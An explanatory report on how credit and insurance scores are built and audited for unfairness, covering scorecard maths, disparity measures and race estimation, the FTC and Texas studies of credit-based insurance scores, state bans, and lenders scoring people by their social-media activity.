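# Auditing machine-learning scores in lending and insurance, and what the record shows about opaque models

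## How credit and insurance scores work and how unfairness in them is measured

A credit score is a number that ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. An insurance score ranks them by how much they are likely to cost an insurer in claims. Lenders and insurers compute both from the records of past customers and use them in underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend to or insure someone and on what terms. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) trace credit scoring to a 1941 study of instalment loans and say that logistic regression, its standard method, became dominant in the 1990s.

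Many firms have since moved to machine learning. By 2021, according to FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), such models were in effect deciding tens of thousands of US credit applications every week. These models combine variables in ways their builders did not write down. US law forbids discrimination in credit and, to varying degrees, in insurance, so regulators, courts and researchers have had to work out how to test scores for unfairness, including scores whose workings nobody can read directly.

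### From past loans to a table of points

A scorecard gives each answer or record a fixed number of points, and the total decides the case. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven built two scorecards from a public file of 150,000 borrowers, using lenders' usual steps. The modeller first defines default, here a payment more than 90 days late, and then divides each variable into ranges, called bins. By convention, every bin holds at least 5 percent of the borrowers, and risk must rise or fall steadily from one bin to the next, so that nobody loses points for earning more.

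Each bin then gets a number, its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln (share of all repaid loans that fall in the bin ÷ share of all defaults that fall in the bin)

In the training data 13,999 borrowers had a monthly income of at least 9,900, and 613 of them defaulted. That bin holds 13.7 percent of the borrowers who repaid and 8.7 percent of those who defaulted. The ratio is about 1.56, and its natural logarithm is 0.45. Incomes between 2,692 and 4,000 come out at −0.34, because that bin holds more than its share of defaults. Borrowers with no recorded income score 0.21, better than average, for reasons the table cannot supply. (Some authors turn the fraction upside down, so that a positive value means more risk.)

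Logistic regression puts the variables together. It treats the logarithm of the odds of repayment, that is, of the number of repaid loans per default, as a weighted sum:

ln(odds) = a + b₁ × WoE₁ + b₂ × WoE₂ + …

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make the observed record of repayments and defaults as probable as possible. The last step, scaling, is pure convenience. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives an example in which 600 points stand for odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 further points double the odds:

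factor = 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.8539

offset = 600 − 28.8539 × ln 50 = 487.12

score = 487.12 + 28.8539 × ln(odds)

An invented applicant has a high income (WoE 0.45) and one late payment (WoE −0.90). The model has a = 2.64, a weight of 0.5 on income and a weight of 0.8 on late payments. The log-odds are 2.64 + 0.225 − 0.72 = 2.145, which gives odds of about 8.5 to 1 and a default risk of about 10.5 percent. The score is 487.12 + 28.8539 × 2.145, or 549. Because the formula is a sum, the score splits into parts that, once rounded, make up the scorecard: 563.3 points that every applicant receives, plus 6.5 for income, minus 20.8 for the late payment.

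On one of Poretschkin's finished scorecards, a borrower gains 8 points for having no payments 30 to 59 days late, loses 13 for one and loses 29 for two or more. Income changes the total only by between −4 and +5 points. Every 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, so, other things equal, the 37-point gap between the best and worst payment records multiplies the odds by 3.6, while the full 9-point income range multiplies them by less than 1.4. Anyone with the scorecard can do this calculation. A lender can also compare a rejected applicant's points in each category with the maximum to see where the applicant fell short.

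A scorecard is easy to read, but the data behind it are incomplete because lenders observe repayment only for people to whom they lent. FinRegLab explains that modellers often fill this gap through reject inference, which uses a model fitted to accepted applicants to guess the outcomes for rejected ones. If the old rules wrongly turned away some group, the guesses may repeat the mistake.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

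A gradient-boosted model is a sum of small decision trees, often hundreds of them. The algorithm fits the first tree to the data and each later tree to the errors that remain. One tree might check whether the applicant uses more than 60 percent of the available credit and, only if so, whether the oldest account is under three years old. The age of the account then matters only for heavy users of credit, which statisticians call an interaction. Each path through a tree ends in a number, which the model adds to the applicant's log-odds.

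A conventional scorecard can't capture an interaction between variables unless the modeller adds it. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of a borrower who uses 85 percent of a credit limit, which has the same weight of evidence (WoE) whether the borrower's file is fifteen years old and spotless or two years old with recent late payments. They propose measuring what a variable adds once the rest of the applicant's record is known. If people with the same remaining record default 10 percent of the time, and the applicant's card balances raise that to 20 percent, the odds of default go from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, and the balances supply ln 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. For another applicant, the same balances may supply almost no evidence or may lower the odds of default. In their simulation, the effect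 of file age changed direction with credit use, and ordinary WoE often missed it.

A boosted model leaves "no scorecard-style coefficient table to give a regulator", as Kanziga and colleagues put it. Checking variables one at a time also becomes unreliable, because a variable that looks harmless alone can matter a great deal, and deleting a variable may not remove its influence. Sudjianto and Burakov show this with two small constructed examples. In the first, a borrower has two yes-or-no traits, each as random as a coin flip, and the risk of default depends only on whether the two differ. Neither trait predicts default alone, but together they predict everything that can be predicted. In the second, two variables are copies of each other, so deleting either one changes nothing, even though the whole score may depend on the information they share.

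Poretschkin orders modeling methods by how much of the model the data determine. In logistic regression, the data determine only the weights in a formula chosen beforehand. In a decision tree, they also determine which questions come in which order. In a neural network, they determine the intermediate features too, and those features may not correspond to anything a loan officer has a name for.

Firms accept opaque models because they predict better. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Kanziga and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. They also tested a compromise, a logistic scorecard with a boosted correction. On Taiwanese credit data, its AUC was 0.776, which was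 0.057 higher than the scorecard alone and about the same as a fully boosted model.

The compromise was more opaque for some groups than for others. On survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, the opaque correction weighed heavily in the result more often for rural people than for urban people, by 18 percentage points, and more often for people with at most primary schooling than for the better educated, by 32 points. The data held no loan defaults, so the model predicted who had a bank account instead, and the measure of opacity depends partly on the size of the predicted probability. The finding is therefore little more than a reason to check for the same pattern in real lending.

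### What insurers predict

A credit-based insurance score draws on records much like those behind a credit score, such as late payments and credit in use, but insurers fit it to how often people with a given record made claims and how much the insurer paid per claim. Multiplying the two gives the expected cost. In an invented example, drivers in one score band make 5 claims a year per 100 cars, drivers in another make 8, and the average claim costs $4,000. Expected claims are then $200 and $320 per car each year, so the insurer has a case for charging the second band 60 percent more, before expenses.

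Insurance law also sets a different standard from credit law. In the United States, insurance is regulated mostly by the states, whose laws commonly forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Regulators have traditionally interpreted "unfairly discriminatory" in actuarial terms. An insurer may not charge two people different prices if their expected costs are the same, but it may if it can show from claims data that the costs differ. Under that interpretation, a price can burden one racial group much more than others and still be actuarially justified, as long as race itself is not a rating factor. The traditional standard also does not require insurers to look for another way of predicting claims that would burden the group less, whereas credit law has included such a duty.

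### What US credit law forbids

The main federal statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, bars creditors from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans, adds disability and the presence of children. People who share one of these traits form a protected class.

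Regulation B, which implements ECOA, defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and it must serve the creditor's legitimate business interests. The creditor must develop and validate it using accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically.

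BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out that this definition serves only to settle whether a score may use the applicant's age. A lender that leaves age out can use a system that doesn't meet the definition, and Regulation B then classes that system as judgmental, along with decisions by loan officers. A system that meets the definition may use age as a predictor, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. The definition does not address gaps between racial groups, which come under two theories of discrimination.

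Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Putting race into a scoring formula is a clear example, and good intentions are no defence. Using a close stand-in, or proxy, for race is equally unlawful. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), the first report of a law firm appointed to examine an online lender, notes that agencies and courts have never clearly defined a proxy. The term is commonly understood to mean a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with the protected trait. A small geographic area is the standard example where housing is segregated, and a preference for Spanish is another.

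The definition is hard to apply because it depends on why a variable is predictive. Income, for example, correlates with race in the United States, but it also affects whether a person can repay. A first check is to measure how well each variable predicts race on its own. This check is incomplete for a learned model, because two variables that each predict race poorly may identify it when combined, just as the two coin-flip traits together identify a defaulter.

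Disparate impact concerns rules that are neutral on their face. Relman Colfax set out the analysis in three steps:

1. Does the practice disproportionately disadvantage a protected class?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need? Predicting default is one. A practice that serves none is unlawful, and the inquiry ends here.
3. If it does serve a need, would a reasonable alternative serve the same need with a smaller disparity? If such a less discriminatory alternative exists, keeping the original practice is unlawful.

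Regulation B recognised the theory of disparate impact, which it called the effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a new federal rule removed the test on July 21, 2026. The Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact can occur separately. A model can have a disparate impact without using any proxy for a protected trait, and one that uses a proxy may still approve every group at the same rate. A lender can raise the business-need defence only if its rule is neutral. A score that predicts default equally well for Black and white applicants may still reject far more Black applicants, which leaves open the third step of a disparate-impact claim, whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet the lender's need.

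### Measuring a gap

For decisions with two outcomes, such as approval and denial, the usual measure is the adverse impact ratio (AIR):

AIR = approval rate of the protected class ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose a lender approves 510 of 1,000 Black applicants and 2,400 of 4,000 white applicants. The approval rates are 51 and 60 percent, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 0.85. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

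For outcomes on a scale, such as interest rates or the scores themselves, testers use the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average for the protected class − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation across everyone

If Black borrowers pay 21.0 percent interest on average and white borrowers 19.2 percent, and the standard deviation is 7.5 points (these figures are also invented), the SMD is 1.8 ÷ 7.5 = 0.24. Dividing by the standard deviation makes gaps comparable between models that use different scales.

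Both measures came to lending from employment cases, according to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, and both compare outcomes without regard to who would have repaid. US regulators and courts have generally looked at the gap in favorable outcomes, while much academic work on fairness compares error rates, such as how often a model rejects people who would have repaid. The choice matters because the goals conflict. When two groups default at different rates, a score that predicts risk correctly for both will usually have different error rates for each. FinRegLab counted more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness and warns that improving a model by one of them can worsen it by another.

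A disparity also has to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A common rule for approval rates requires a difference of more than two standard deviations. In the invented example above, where the AIR is 0.85, the difference is about 5.2 standard deviations, well above that threshold. With a tenth of the applicants (51 of 100 approved against 240 of 400), the AIR is still 0.85, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard deviations, so the tester could not rule out chance. In a very large sample, even a tiny disparity can be significant. With 200,000 applicants in one group and 800,000 in the other, approval rates of 59.4 and 60 percent differ by nearly five standard deviations, although the AIR is 0.99.

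The second criterion, practical significance, is whether the gap is big enough to matter. US employment regulators have long used a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, which treats a gap as big enough if the AIR is below 0.80. In its second report on the same lender, Relman Colfax used stricter limits, an AIR below 0.90 or an SMD above 0.30, which it described as common among financial institutions. It argued that a smaller gap is enough to justify looking for a better model because a lender can rebuild and retest an automated model fairly easily. Courts disagree on whether a plaintiff has to show practical significance.

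The limit also affects which alternatives a lender can adopt. Relman Colfax described a hypothetical replacement model that raises the AIR for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the AIR for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The drop for women would rule out the model if any statistically significant worsening were disqualifying, but not under a limit of 0.90, because 0.98 is still above it.

These cut-offs are conventions, and a gap that passes can still cost people money. The SMD of 0.24 in the example passes, but it comes to about $180 a year for every $10,000 owed. When a lender approves nearly everyone, the AIR can look close to equal even though denial rates differ widely. Approval rates of 95 and 98 percent give an AIR of 0.97, but the first group's denial rate is two and a half times the second's.

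### Estimating race from a name and an address

To compute these measures, a tester needs to know who belongs to which group. Federal disclosure law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race. For most other loans, the law generally forbids lenders to ask, in order to keep race out of lending decisions, so testers lack the data as well. They therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, has also used.

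BISG starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname, taken from census tables, and corrects it for where the applicant lives. By Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Here P(place | race) is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the applicant's small census area. In an invented example, 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black, 55 percent are white and 5 percent are other, and the applicant's area is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans but only 1 in every 100,000 members of each other group. Multiplying each surname share by the matching number per 100,000 gives 0.40 × 3 = 1.20 for Black, 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for white and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for other, which add up to 1.80. The applicant therefore has a 1.20 ÷ 1.80 = 67 percent probability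 of being Black, 31 percent of being white and 3 percent of being other. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where a person lives. It also assumes that loan applicants resemble their neighbours, which may not be true in a fast-changing district.

Testers can weight applicants by these probabilities, so that this applicant counts as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.31 of a white one. They can also assign applicants to a group only when the probability meets a threshold, often 80 percent, which would exclude this applicant from the test. Relman Colfax used weights and left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for them.

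Even when the probabilities are right on average, either method can misstate a gap. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of applicants, all of them Black or white. Applicants are 80 percent Black in the first district and 20 percent Black in the second, and BISG gives each applicant the matching probability of being Black. Lender A approves 48 percent of Black applicants and 60 percent of white applicants in both districts. Lender B approves Black and white applicants in the same district at the same rate, which is 45 percent in the first district and 65 percent in the second.

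| | True AIR | AIR with weights | AIR with an 80 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A (gap by race within each district) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Lender B (gap only between districts) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

For lender A, weighting mixes the two groups' approval rates, so a serious disparity passes the 0.90 limit. For lender B, weighting is exact, but the threshold method overstates the disparity because it counts everyone in the first district as Black and everyone in the second as white. The direction of the error depends on how race, place and approval are connected, which is roughly what the test was meant to find out. An AIR of 0.92 from BISG weights is therefore weaker reassurance than it looks, particularly if the tester suspects that approval rates differ by race among people with similar names and addresses.

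### What an auditor can get hold of

An auditor's conclusions also depend on access, which comes in roughly three levels. At the lowest level, the auditor sees only outputs (decisions or prices), which they gather from customers or public filings or obtain by submitting made-up applications that differ in one detail. With these, the auditor can compute an AIR or SMD if they know or can estimate who belongs to which group, and can show that changing one answer changes a price. But that result may hold only for the profile tested. In a model with many interactions between variables, the same change can help one applicant and hurt another, so the average effect over many profiles may be near zero.

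At the next level, the firm hands over data as well as outputs. FinRegLab distinguishes four kinds of information: the model's input variables, its predictions, the applicants' protected traits (known or estimated) and what later happened to the loans. With all four, an auditor can check whether the score predicts equally well for each group, which is relevant to the second step of a disparate-impact case. The auditor can also test whether the inputs predict race, and can fit a simpler, readable model that approximates the original. The approximation may be wrong exactly where the original is complicated. Rejected applicants have no loan outcomes, so the auditor still cannot directly count those the model rejected by mistake.

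The highest level of access lets an auditor retrain the model with variables dropped or altered, then compare the new version's accuracy and disparities with those of the old. An auditor with only the data can blank out a variable and see how the existing score changes, but that shows little about what a retrained model would do, since the algorithm may recover the same information from a near-copy of the deleted variable. The third step of a disparate-impact case concerns models that the lender has not built, and someone has to build one to find out whether it predicts as well with a smaller disparity.

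## The US inquiry into credit-based insurance scores

US insurers had long counted a bankruptcy against home insurance applicants, but they began to study the rest of the credit file only in the early 1980s. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), Fair Isaac, which already built credit scores, introduced the first modern insurance score in 1993 to predict home insurance claims. It added a score for car insurance in 1995, and the data company ChoicePoint introduced a rival at about the same time. Competition then spread the practice. The insurer Progressive had used its risk predictions to find safe drivers whom other companies overcharged and win some of them over with lower prices. Its rivals responded by improving their own predictions, and credit files were a fairly cheap way to do it. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers, with 72 percent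 of the market, all used scores.

Many customers could not see what a late credit-card payment had to do with driving. In Texas, credit-related complaints to the state regulator rose from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) found that the score alone could change a customer's price by as little as 11 percent at one insurer and as much as 400 percent at another. As insurers adopted scores or relied on them more, rates rose or fell by more than 40 percent for almost a tenth of car policyholders. Critics argued that scoring penalized people for an illness, a lost job or an error in their credit file, and raised prices for racial minorities.

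### The Texas study

The Texas legislature had ordered that report. The regulator required six large insurance groups to provide records on about 2 million policies. It obtained policyholders' race from the state's Department of Public Safety and identified Hispanic policyholders by surname. Black policyholders' average scores were roughly 10 to 35 percent worse than those of white policyholders, and Hispanic policyholders' were 5 to 25 percent worse.

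A supplement tested whether the score added anything to what insurers already knew from variables such as territory, age and driving record, and found that it did. After the analysts accounted for the other variables, the worst-scored tenth of policyholders still typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims experience of the best-scored tenth. In a covering letter, Montemayor (2005), the state's insurance commissioner, admitted he had suspected that scores only duplicated the other variables and served as a surrogate for something unlawful. If so, he would have had grounds for a ban. Without those grounds, he wrote, he could not ban a practice that burdened some groups more than others as long as claims data supported it.

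His inference has a gap, because the Texas claims model did not include race. A score that worked partly as a proxy for race would also have added information beyond territory and driving record. Testing whether the score did so required adding race to the model.

### The federal data

In 2003, Congress directed the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, to study the relationship between credit-based insurance scores and claims, controlling for race and other protected traits. It also asked the agency to find out whether a different score could predict claims as well with less harm to protected classes.

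The commission used part of a database that industry trade associations had commissioned for their own study, rather than ordering insurers to supply records. Five firms, with 27 percent of the car insurance market, agreed to share their data with the commission, and others refused. The data covered 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001, each with a ChoicePoint score for the first person named on it. Intermediaries removed the names and hid the companies' identities. If one firm never recorded a variable, they blanked out 5 percent of the other firms' entries for it so that a missing entry would not identify the firm. ChoicePoint added 180 credit variables per person and a separate record of claims from an exchange to which most large insurers report.

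Insurers do not record race, so the commission's economists had to get it from other sources. For a sub-sample of 400,000 policies, the credit bureau Experian searched for Social Security numbers and birth dates, and the Social Security Administration matched them to the race people had given when they applied for a card. This produced usable answers for 298,085 people, but 162,755 of them had answered only before 1981, when the form offered just "White", "Black" and "Other". The economists left "Black" answers unchanged. For the rest, they studied people who had filled in both the old and new forms, and used surname, sex, birthplace and census block to estimate how each person would answer the new one. A customer could then count as, say, 85 percent white, 10 percent Asian and 5 percent Hispanic. The method resembles BISG, but for nearly everyone it starts from a race the person once reported.

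Black drivers made up 4.3 percent of the sample but 8.4 percent of US car owners, and Hispanic drivers made up 2.8 percent of the sample but 7.8 percent of owners. The economists weighted the records to match the national figures.

### Scores, claims and prices

Scores predicted claims. The worst-scored tenth of drivers cost insurers $119 a year per car in damage to other people's property, compared with $63 for the best-scored tenth. After the economists adjusted for age, driving history and other standard variables, the ratio between the two groups fell from nearly 2 to 1.7. Low scorers made more claims, but their claims were not larger, except those for theft and similar losses. The score is a weak predictor for any one driver, because even the worst-scored tenth made only 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars.

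Scores differed sharply by race. Among Black customers, 26 percent had scores in the lowest tenth and 3 percent had scores in the highest. Age, sex and neighborhood income explained little of the difference. Adjusting for all three moved the median Black customer only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

The economists estimated the effect on prices by predicting each customer's claims with and without the score. They treated the difference as the change in premium a competitive market would produce. They could not use actual premiums because insurers had probably set most of them without scores.

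| Group | Percentile of the median score | Share whose predicted cost rises | Average change in predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23rd | 64% | +10.0% |
| Hispanic | 32nd | 53% | +4.2% |
| Asian | 52nd | 34% | −4.9% |
| White | 54th | 38% | −1.6% |

### Adding race to the claims model

A variable can predict claims by standing in for something the model leaves out. Suppose members of group A cost an average of $150 a year in claims and members of group B $100, whatever their scores, and that group A makes up 60 percent of low scorers but 20 percent of high scorers. Low scorers then cost $130 on average and high scorers $110. In a model that omits group membership, the score appears to account for the $20 difference, but adding group membership reduces the score's effect to zero. If low scorers cost more than high scorers within each group, an effect remains.

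The Federal Trade Commission first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial group. They did, so the scores could not be purely a proxy for race. They could still be a partial proxy if the groups' average claims differed for reasons the other variables did not capture. Among drivers with the same recorded characteristics other than score, Black and white drivers' claims for damage to other people's property were almost the same. In the same comparison, Black drivers' claims cost 48 percent more for injuries to others, 43 percent more for collision damage to the driver's own car, and 63 percent more under comprehensive cover, which pays for theft, fire and hail.

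The economists then fitted the claims model twice. Both versions included the score, but only the second included race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. The table gives the predicted cost of the worst-scored tenth as a multiple of the predicted cost of the best-scored tenth.

| Type of cover | Without race and income | With race and income |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to others' property | 1.70 | 1.73 |
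| Injuries to others | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The drop for comprehensive cover is the largest and the least reliable. The study used property-damage claims to measure local risk, but these are a poor guide to where cars are stolen, so the effect attributed to race may reflect differences between neighborhoods.

Finally, the economists recalculated everyone's expected claims using the score's effects from the second model but leaving out the effects of race and income. The score now raised Black drivers' predicted cost by 8.9 percent instead of 10.0, and Hispanic drivers' by 3.5 percent instead of 4.2. The differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, are the proxy effect, which is about a ninth of the increase for Black drivers and a sixth of the increase for Hispanic drivers. Other rating variables had proportionally similar proxy effects.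 For example, the measure of local risk raised Black drivers' predicted cost by 5.4 percent without the controls and 4.7 percent with them.

This is good evidence against the theory that insurance scores work mainly by revealing race. It concerns disparate treatment by proxy and has little bearing on disparate impact, since nearly nine-tenths of the extra cost to Black drivers remained. The estimated proxy effect may also be somewhat low. It shrank when the economists used only the racial make-up of each person's census block, as expected, because a less accurate measure of race removes less of race's influence. The same error must affect their main estimate to some degree, probably more for Hispanic and Asian drivers than for Black drivers, whose own answers about their race they could mostly use.

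### Trying to build a fairer score

To answer Congress's question about alternatives, the economists needed a benchmark. Comparing a new model with a commercial score would have favored the new model, because a model always does unusually well on the claims in its own training data. They therefore built their own score from the 180 credit variables, adding whichever variable most improved the prediction of claims at each step, until they had fifteen. Six of the fifteen concerned delinquencies. The score multiplies together one factor for each variable, whereas a scorecard adds points. The economists' score placed 27 percent of Black customers in the lowest tenth.

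For one alternative score, the economists kept race, ethnicity and neighborhood income in the model while selecting credit variables, so that no variable would be chosen because it revealed them. Thirteen of the fifteen variables stayed the same. For another, they used only white customers, among whom race cannot predict anything. Eight variables changed, but the new ones also measured late payments, heavy debts and applications for credit. Both scores predicted claims about as well as the benchmark, and neither changed how Black and Hispanic customers scored relative to others. This is unsurprising, given the small proxy effect. If late payments predict claims within every group and are more common in some groups than in others, removing what they reveal about race does not close the gap in scores.

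A third model penalized variables for revealing race. For every candidate, the economists calculated R², the share of variation a variable explains, once for claims and once for whether the customer was white or from a minority. They divided each figure by the highest that any candidate reached and chose the variable with the largest value of:

relative R² for claims − 2 × relative R² for race

With invented figures, a late-payment variable rated 0.9 for predicting claims and 0.6 for predicting race gets 0.9 − (2 × 0.6) = −0.3. It ranks below a count of accounts rated 0.4 for claims and 0.1 for race, which gets 0.4 − (2 × 0.1) = 0.2. The finished score included no direct measure of delinquencies. It cut the share of Black customers in the lowest tenth from 27 percent to 14 percent, but it predicted claims much less well for every type of coverage. When the economists stopped doubling the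 race figure, the gaps between groups became much larger again.

The commission concluded that no such score was readily available but conceded that someone might still build one. Its search was narrow. It assessed variables mostly one at a time, which can miss information that appears only when they are combined. It also reported in detail only one score that traded accuracy for smaller gaps, so Congress could not see whether a small loss of accuracy would have narrowed the gaps by a useful amount. Later experiments on lending models have compared far more candidates. The commission also drew all its alternatives from the credit file, although Congress might equally have wanted to know whether insurers could replace the file with something else.

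### Objections to the data and the missing cause

Four of the five commissioners voted to release the report. Leibowitz (2007), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz*, accepted that scores were not principally a proxy for race but called the results "no cause for celebration". The dissenter, Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, distrusted the data. The commission can compel companies to answer questions under oath, and it had sent such orders to 99 oil companies for an inquiry into gasoline prices. For this report, it used data that some insurers had chosen to provide, taken from a study sponsored by their own industry, with the companies' identities hidden. Harbour argued that the true proxy effect might be larger because the data were so incomplete. The Honolulu Advertiser quoted a joint statement in which consumer groups compared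 the study to research on smoking that used data picked by the tobacco industry.

Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Study of Insurance Scores Pursuant to Section 215*, replied that insurers hold no data on race and so could not have known which records to alter to get a particular result. They also pointed to ChoicePoint's separate claims records, which showed the same link between scores and claims, and to Texas, where the regulator had used its legal powers and found the same broad pattern. The majority and Harbour also disagreed about whether the insurers had vouched for their data in writing. The majority cited a letter from the actuaries who had handled the records, but Harbour read it as confirming that the insurers had not done so.

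The reply deals well with deliberate tampering. It is weaker on selection, because the separate claims records covered the same five firms' customers and could not show what customers of the missing firms were like. The Texas study is better evidence for the link between scores and claims and for the gaps between groups, but it did not measure the size of the proxy effect.

Critics also objected that nobody could explain why scores predict claims. In ConsumerAffairs' *Consumers Dispute FTC Report on Insurance Credit Scoring* (2007), they argued that if insurers didn't have to show a meaningful connection, they could price by hair color. The commission had considered several explanations. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, people short of cash may claim for small dents that others would pay for themselves, and low scorers may drive more miles. It could test only one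 explanation, that low scorers spend less on maintenance. If poor maintenance explained the link, scores should matter less for newer cars, which have had little time to deteriorate. The worst-scored tenth cost 1.81 times as much as the best-scored tenth among the oldest cars and 1.68 times as much among the newest, so maintenance could explain only a little of the difference.

The scores met insurance law's actuarial standard without an explanation of why they predicted claims, but knowing the cause would help in finding alternatives. If low scorers file more claims because they drive more, an insurer could charge for mileage directly and would have less reason to look at credit files. But the commission's database recorded only whether a car's mileage was above or below 7,500, and it had no mileage data for more than a quarter of cars.

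### Bans and limits in the states

By June 2006, 48 states had regulated insurers' use of credit information, but few had stopped it. Twenty-seven followed a model law that lets insurers use credit as long as it is not the sole reason for refusing a customer or raising a price. Hawaii banned it in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts prevented it through their regulation of rates. Maryland barred insurers from using credit history to underwrite or rate existing customers. Some states required insurers to publish their scoring models. Most insurers responded by using different models in those states, so that competitors could not learn the ones they used elsewhere.

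The Federal Trade Commission looked for side effects by comparing states that allowed scores with four that did not. Between 1996 and 2003, the ratio of uninsured-driver claims to injury claims rose in the states that allowed scores and fell slightly in the other four, as one would expect if higher prices led some people to go without insurance. But most of the change came before 2000, when scores did not yet affect most premiums, and the four states are a poor comparison group.

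Washington state tried to ban credit-based insurance scores in 2021. After a bill stalled in the legislature, as State of Reform reported, Insurance Commissioner Mike Kreidler issued an emergency rule against them. A judge at first let the rule stand, finding that Kreidler had good cause and had not exceeded his office's authority (Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2021), but struck it down later that year. In February 2022, Kreidler adopted a second temporary ban, covering car, home and renters' insurance. Insurers sued again, and the rule never took effect.

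On July 29, 2022, Judge Indu Thomas overturned Kreidler's ban on credit scores. Insurance Journal's *Judge Finds Washington Commissioner Exceeded Authority on Credit Score Ban* (2022) reports that Thomas found credible information in the record that the use of credit scores is discriminatory, but ruled that Kreidler had exceeded the powers of the office because a state statute specifically allowed the practice. Kreidler said that the legislature was the best place to settle the matter, as Hawaii's had done by banning the practice and Colorado's by requiring testing. The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022) announced in August that Kreidler would not appeal. Montemayor had reached much the same view of a commissioner's powers in Texas seventeen years earlier.

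## Scoring people by their social-media activity

In the early 2010s, some lenders and insurers tried to judge customers by their online friends and posts, which, unlike late payments and card balances, are not financial records. Such information is called alternative data because it comes from outside the ordinary credit file or insurance application. Much of what is known about these scores comes from the firms' own descriptions, so the evidence is weaker than for the insurance scores that the Federal Trade Commission studied.

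### SCHUFA's three-day project

In June 2012, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, announced a research project on public web data with the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer-science institute in Potsdam. SCHUFA held about 514 million entries on 66 million people at the time, according to DW's *No Internet credit checks* (2012). The EU's highest court later ruled on SCHUFA's ordinary credit score.

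Newspapers soon obtained a list of ideas for the project. The Local reported that they included finding people's addresses through profiles on Facebook, Twitter and the professional network Xing, searching websites for property and cars, and testing whether personal characteristics were statistically linked to ability or willingness to repay. Only the last idea resembles a credit score. Looking up a debtor's new address is ordinary debt collection, but the public debate hardly distinguished between the two. Consumer minister Ilse Aigner, quoted in the Daily Maverick, said SCHUFA must not become the Big Brother of the business world, and the justice minister demanded that it disclose its intentions.

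The Hasso-Plattner-Institut cancelled its contract with SCHUFA three days after the first press release. In the institute's *Schufa-Forschungsprojekt gekündigt* (2012), its director said public misunderstandings had made calm research impossible. SCHUFA therefore never built a system that read anyone's profile. The scientist due to lead the project told DW that the leaked papers were only brainstorming and that Facebook posts could hardly reveal whether an individual was creditworthy. The project might have tested that opinion, and its first results were due in September.

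He also complained that private companies and other countries would now take up the question, though some already had. A year later, Meister's *Willst du einen Kredit aber nur wenn uns deine Facebook Freunde passen* cited Kreditech, a Hamburg lender that evaluated up to 8,000 pieces of data, including some from Facebook, eBay and Amazon accounts.

### Borrowers judged by their friends

Lenddo started lending in the Philippines in 2011 and soon expanded to Mexico and Colombia. It targeted people who had jobs but little access to banks. Fortune's *Can this tiny startup be the definitive lender for the world's emerging* (2014) described a typical borrower as a call-centre worker in the Philippines who earned $450 a month and borrowed about a month's pay.

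Lenddo scored applicants partly by the people they knew. Applicants gave the company access to their social-media accounts and found contacts who would vouch for them. According to Privacy International's *Fintech's dirty little secret?*, Lenddo's founder, Jeff Stewart, called this way of scoring "PageRank for people", after Google's method of ranking a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Friends with good scores raised an applicant's score, and friends of friends counted too. A friend who had repaid Lenddo late lowered the score, especially if the two were often in touch.

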